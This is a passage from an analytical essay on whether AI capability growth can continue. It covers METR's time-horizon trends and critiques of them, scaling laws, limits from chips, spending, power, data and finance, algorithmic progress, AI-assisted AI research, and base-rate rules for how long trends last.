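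They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's ability is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, the training that teaches a system to work through a problem step by step before answering. Base ability and the reasoning boost each follow an S-curve. In this model, base ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, just after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. They proved that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing quickly until the last one passes its inflection point, much as successive engine types kept the flight speed record rising. Growth would then level off without another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

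Ge and colleagues made only limited claims for their curves, which they had tested only on the data used to fit them. Their second model also had more parameters than METR's exponential, so its closer fit was weak evidence that it was the better model. They considered continued exponential growth plausible, and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

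The simple S-curve soon proved wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data used to fit it and had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours on the original tasks, above the curve's ceiling. That result was inconclusive on its own because the confidence interval ran from under two hours to 21. For Opus 4.6, however, the lower bound was 5.3 hours, which was also above the ceiling.

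The second model has lasted longer because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026. The November update shows no levelling-off since then, but that is only a few months of data. The model is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute continued growth to a new breakthrough.

### What a doubling measures

A strong model's time horizon, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time, depends on a handful of tasks, because a model that solves most of the longest tasks leaves few failures from which to locate that point. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that measurements above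 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but most of their human times are also estimates.

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the growth rate less than the time horizons. If METR recorded every task as twice its true length, every horizon would double but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without assuming that the human times were exact, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

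An error that grows with task length would be more serious. The time horizon doubled about seven and a half times between GPT-4, at four minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. If the longest tasks really take people half as long as METR estimates, and its estimates for short tasks are correct, one of those doublings is spurious and the true doubling time is about 15% longer. The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and growth seem slower.

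Even if human task times are measured perfectly, equal ratios of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks for 26 AI models, and let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line against the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. The curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did.

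Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results supports METR's chart. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time, the points nearly matched METR's after rescaling. The flat stretch mainly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Today's models are far beyond that range, so the flat stretch is a poor reason to expect growth in their horizons to slow.

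Gregory Lewis, another critic whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects to reading growth rates off such charts at all. A higher score shows that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score could be a large gain in ability or a trivial one. Judging whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal gains in ability, and nobody has built one. Measuring progress in chips by the number of transistors avoids this problem because transistors can be counted.

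METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which are easy to understand but are a unit of time rather than ability. The same data show exponential growth in hours and linear growth in the logarithm of hours, and nothing in the data determines which is closer to "ability". A model with twice the horizon is therefore not necessarily twice as capable. This problem doesn't affect forecasts of the horizon itself. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was about which tasks a model would complete, so it could turn out too low whatever the right scale for intelligence is.

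### Benchmarks and real work

METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Most work depends on earlier conversations, on other people, and on goals that no program can score. In follow-up studies, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting levels.

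Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the gap between estimated and actual AI performance is much larger than most forecasters assume. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Figures from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long.

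The benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are indirect estimates. METR had not measured those models' 80% horizons, so the estimates are based on scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, converted into hours. Also, unlike METR's tasks, some of the real ones may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of a company's requests were like that, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, that alone would make the 80% horizon more than five times shorter, which could explain a good part, but not all, of a 33-fold gap.

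Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, real work that lagged behind the benchmark by a constant factor of 33 to 41 would follow the same exponential about a year and a half later. But Naam found that between June and October 2026 the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, benchmark trends will overstate the growth rate of useful work as well as its level, but four months of data from one company are too few to tell whether it will.

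OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on the tasks its employees gave them than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. This is expected given how companies train models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. A benchmark of checkable tasks therefore samples the kind of work at which models are improving fastest.

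METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful enough to adopt. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models show signs of improvement here too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the test-design task, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". Forecasters cannot calculate a doubling time from verbal grades on so few tasks, so those who care most about this kind of work have almost nothing to extrapolate.

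## What continued AI growth depends on

Companies have improved AI models largely by training them with more computing power each year. How long the models keep improving therefore depends on how long companies can keep adding computing power, and on whether better methods can compensate when that growth slows.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by guessing the next word in a text over and over. Researchers call its average error on these guesses the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training:

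loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

As with the experience curve, each equal percentage cut in the loss requires multiplying the input, here compute, by the same factor. If compute grows fivefold a year, the loss falls by about 8% a year, and if compute only doubles, the loss falls by 3.4%. If a developer adds the same amount of compute every year, the eleventh year's addition increases its total by 10% and cuts the loss by only 0.5%.

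No model can predict every word of a text, so part of the loss, or prediction error, can't be removed. The estimated exponent relating loss to compute depends on how researchers treat that part. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula that separates it out. The remaining loss falls with an exponent of about 0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times the compute. That is much less than the million-fold increase that an exponent of 0.05 would require, but steady progress still requires exponential growth in compute.

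A modest fall in the loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, according to Epoch AI. By Kaplan's formula, that increase would lower the loss by 37%. GPT-2 produced rudimentary text, while GPT-4 could solve difficult problems. The formula does not predict which tasks a model with a given loss can complete.

### Training compute and the supply of chips

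Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The supply of chips is now growing more slowly. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

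METR's time horizons grew faster after 2023, so a slowdown in chip sales does not immediately slow the models' progress. One reason is that the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes roughly 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025 to OpenAI and Anthropic together. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5-fold a year, they will use all of it by mid-2029, and from then on their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

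A single training run has more room to grow because it uses only a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated that the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity. It projected that training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year while installed capacity grew 2.3-fold. At those rates, one run would need all the world's AI chips after five to seven years.

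### How many doublings of spending are left

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025. According to Fortune, by October 2026 they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, 80% more than in 2025. That would be about 0.6% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year.

The table shows how far that spending could grow, assuming constant world output. Allowing for normal output growth would delay each date by a year at most.

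| Share of world output | Yearly spending | Doublings from $740 billion | First year above this level at 80% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 0.7 | 2027 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 3.0 | 2030 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 4.0 | 2031 |
| 25% | $30 trillion | 5.3 | 2033 |
| 100% | $120 trillion | 7.3 | 2035 |

About a quarter of world output goes into investment, including houses, roads and factories. British railway investment peaked at around 7% of national output during the mania of the 1840s. After three or four more doublings, four companies would be spending a share of world output that few investment booms have reached even in one country.

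Growth in AI spending may already be slowing. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the growth rate at 85% in 2024 and an estimated 76% in 2026, and projects that it will keep falling until 2030. But it also reports that companies raised their spending plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026. A forecast based on the earlier plans would have been too low, as the International Energy Agency's forecasts for solar power were.

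Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world's AI spending to more than double every year, even as chips get cheaper. Sustaining that growth in spending from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow far faster.

Slower growth in spending would not stop progress at once. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year, and chips already in use keep working. If spending stayed flat, the computing power added each year would still grow by about 30%, compared with 150% now.

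### Electricity, chips, data and time

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could physically keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, regardless of cost. That growth would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times as many as for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which had the largest run in Epoch's more recent summary. The table gives Epoch's 80% ranges for the largest run each constraint would allow.

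| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity, using sites across the United States | 40–4,000 |
| Chip production | 200–10,000 |
| Training data | 120–400,000 |
| Delays as signals pass between chips | 6,000–200,000 |

Electricity was the resource most likely to run short first. Epoch started from Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose training needed 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 5,000 times as large. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama 3.1 used, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

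Construction has kept up with that path so far. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's summary has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, the record will reach 6 gigawatts in about two years. A 6-gigawatt site would cost about $190 billion at the same cost per gigawatt, or $300 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given as an upper figure, according to The Information.

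Larger projects also take longer. Renting a few hundred chips takes days, but building a data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory four to five. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use. Investors then wait longer to see whether the last expansion paid off. Epoch calculated that these delays would push the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

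That slowdown has not appeared yet. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year at the time of the analysis. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put OpenAI's growth at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold. However, the longest delays apply to projects several times larger than today's, so the forecast has not been fully tested.

Developers have also increased compute by making training runs about 20% longer each year. Few want to train for much more than a year, because better methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to about 4.2-fold.

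Data is the hardest constraint to assess. The datasets behind general-purpose models recently grew 2.7-fold a year, far faster than people produce new text. Epoch AI expects developers to turn to images, video and model-generated text, especially worked solutions to problems with checkable answers. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the GreaterWrong website, argues that training on such solutions may mostly bring out abilities a model already has, so it could not fully replace natural text. In the essay's forecast, funding would also reach its limits, so compute would grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years.

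### Better algorithms

Researchers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to getting 2.8 times as much compute from the same chips each year.

If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient at using it, "effective compute" grows 14-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply about 40% of that growth, so effective compute would grow at about 40% of its present speed if actual compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace. If actual compute doubled each year, effective compute would grow at about 65% of its present speed.

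Algorithms might not keep improving at the same pace, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI finds some evidence for this dependence and treats it as a major uncertainty. If the dependence is strong, slower growth in computing power would also slow the algorithmic progress that was expected to make up for it.

### Borrowing for the next doubling

For years the largest technology companies paid for data centres out of their profits. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth therefore depends increasingly on lenders. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over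 twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from financially solid companies.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI growth. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. In the largest deal, a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the lenders with that protection accepted 5.75% interest, while those without it, who are also last in line for repayment, receive 8.5%. Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

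The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 gives a more worrying assessment. It describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Broadcom deal shows how circular financing can do this. If Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would both lose a large customer and have to cover Anthropic's debts. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent took a similar risk in the late 1990s by lending to their customers, and lost heavily when those customers failed.

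Epoch's conclusion and the Bank's warning are compatible, because the guarantees that make borrowing easier now would make a downturn worse. Much depends on whether revenue keeps up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. That is faster than the growth in Anthropic's or OpenAI's compute spending. If it continues, the debts will become easier to carry, but lenders are relying on a growth rate with a record of only three years.

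### AI that does AI research

AI models can write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better model may speed up the development of its successor. Computing had some of this feedback earlier, since engineers have long used computers to design chips. By contrast, a solar panel cannot help design the next one, and a new church member does not make the missionaries better at their work.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR's staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If the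 old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, the pace without AI's help would have been 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives about 1.7, the AI Futures Project's figure for how much AI is speeding up progress.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up in late 2025. This matters because extra compute would be an ordinary input, subject to limits on spending. But METR also thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed.

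The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Results from unreleased models make it hard to believe that there was a single jump and no lasting acceleration, although someone who looked only at publicly released models could argue this, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

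METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR's judgement is more credible because it took no payment and was free to disclose that the redactions had happened, but readers still have to rely on that judgement.

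Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its work had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true. As chips improved, each doubling took more researchers than the last, and AI labour may similarly be sustaining a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed.

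Large gains in coding can produce much smaller gains in research. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of other work, research would go only twice as fast even if AI wrote all the code instantly. Thomas Kwa of METR modelled how much Anthropic's roughly eightfold increase in code output had sped up its research. The answer depends on how easily extra code can substitute for other work, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

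Progress will keep accelerating only if each doubling of AI capability increases research effort by more than it increases the difficulty of the next doubling. Based on figures from Bloom and colleagues, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If AI research were similar, growth would be hyperbolic as long as each doubling of capability added more than 14% to the effective research effort. Estimates of the real figures vary widely, partly because AI research also requires computing power for experiments and money to pay for it.

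Von Foerster's population formula relied on a similar loop, which broke when people chose to have fewer children. The loop in AI could break if experiments ran short of computing power, or if models remained poor at choosing what to investigate. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so outsiders have little evidence for judging a longer forecast.

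Forecasters have underestimated this feedback so far. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Lasting as long again

Someone who distrusts all these estimates can instead use the rule that a trend lasts about as long again as it already has. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, dates the start of the current period of AI progress to 2019, seven years ago, and gives it a 22% chance of ending within the next two years.

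This figure assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend, which has lasted seven years so far, ends within the next two, at least 7/9 of its life has already passed. The chance that a random moment falls in the last 2/9 of the trend's life is 2/9, or about 22%. By the same reasoning, the trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more years.

The result depends on the starting date.

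| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, the start of Epoch's estimate of a six-month doubling in training compute | 16 | 11% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for OpenAI's first GPT model | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, his date for the "scaling era" | 7 | 22% |
| About 2023, when METR's time horizons began to double faster | 3 | 40% |

Alexander counts from when the trend last changed shape, which supports the last row. But the trend can also change shape by speeding up, as it did around 2023, so the 40% chance of change covers both speed-ups and slowdowns.

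The rule also assumes a particular distribution of lifetimes, known as a Pareto distribution. In its general form, a trend that has lasted T years ends within the next s years with a probability of

1 − (T / (T + s))^a

Alexander's 22% comes from setting a to 1. The chance rises to 40% with a = 2, which makes long-lived trends rarer, and falls to 12% with a = 0.5. Alexander says he does not know what the assumption means for AI, so he has no particular reason to prefer 1.

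People also tend to make projections when growth looks impressive, which may be near its peak, rather than at a random moment. Processor clock speeds had risen for 21 years when Intel forecast 10 GHz, but kept to the required pace for only four more. The aircraft speed record had risen for half a century by 1965, then immediately fell behind its trend. But Moore's yearly doubling lasted about ten years after he projected it from six years of data. If the rule were right, about half of all trends would last longer after the projection than before it. Most well-known ones did not, though people may remember the failures better.

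The strongest objection to the rule is that it leaves out what we know about the inputs to AI growth. The rule gives an even chance of seven more years of 80% growth in the four companies' capital spending. That would bring their spending to about $45 trillion in 2033, more than a third of today's world output, which is close to impossible unless AI transforms the economy first.

The rule is harder to reject for AI capabilities, because better algorithms and AI research could keep them growing after spending levels off. Under the rule, the trend since 2019 has a 36% chance of ending by 2030. A forecaster who expects spending to reach its limits around then, and doubts that AI research can fully replace it, should put the chance of a slowdown higher.
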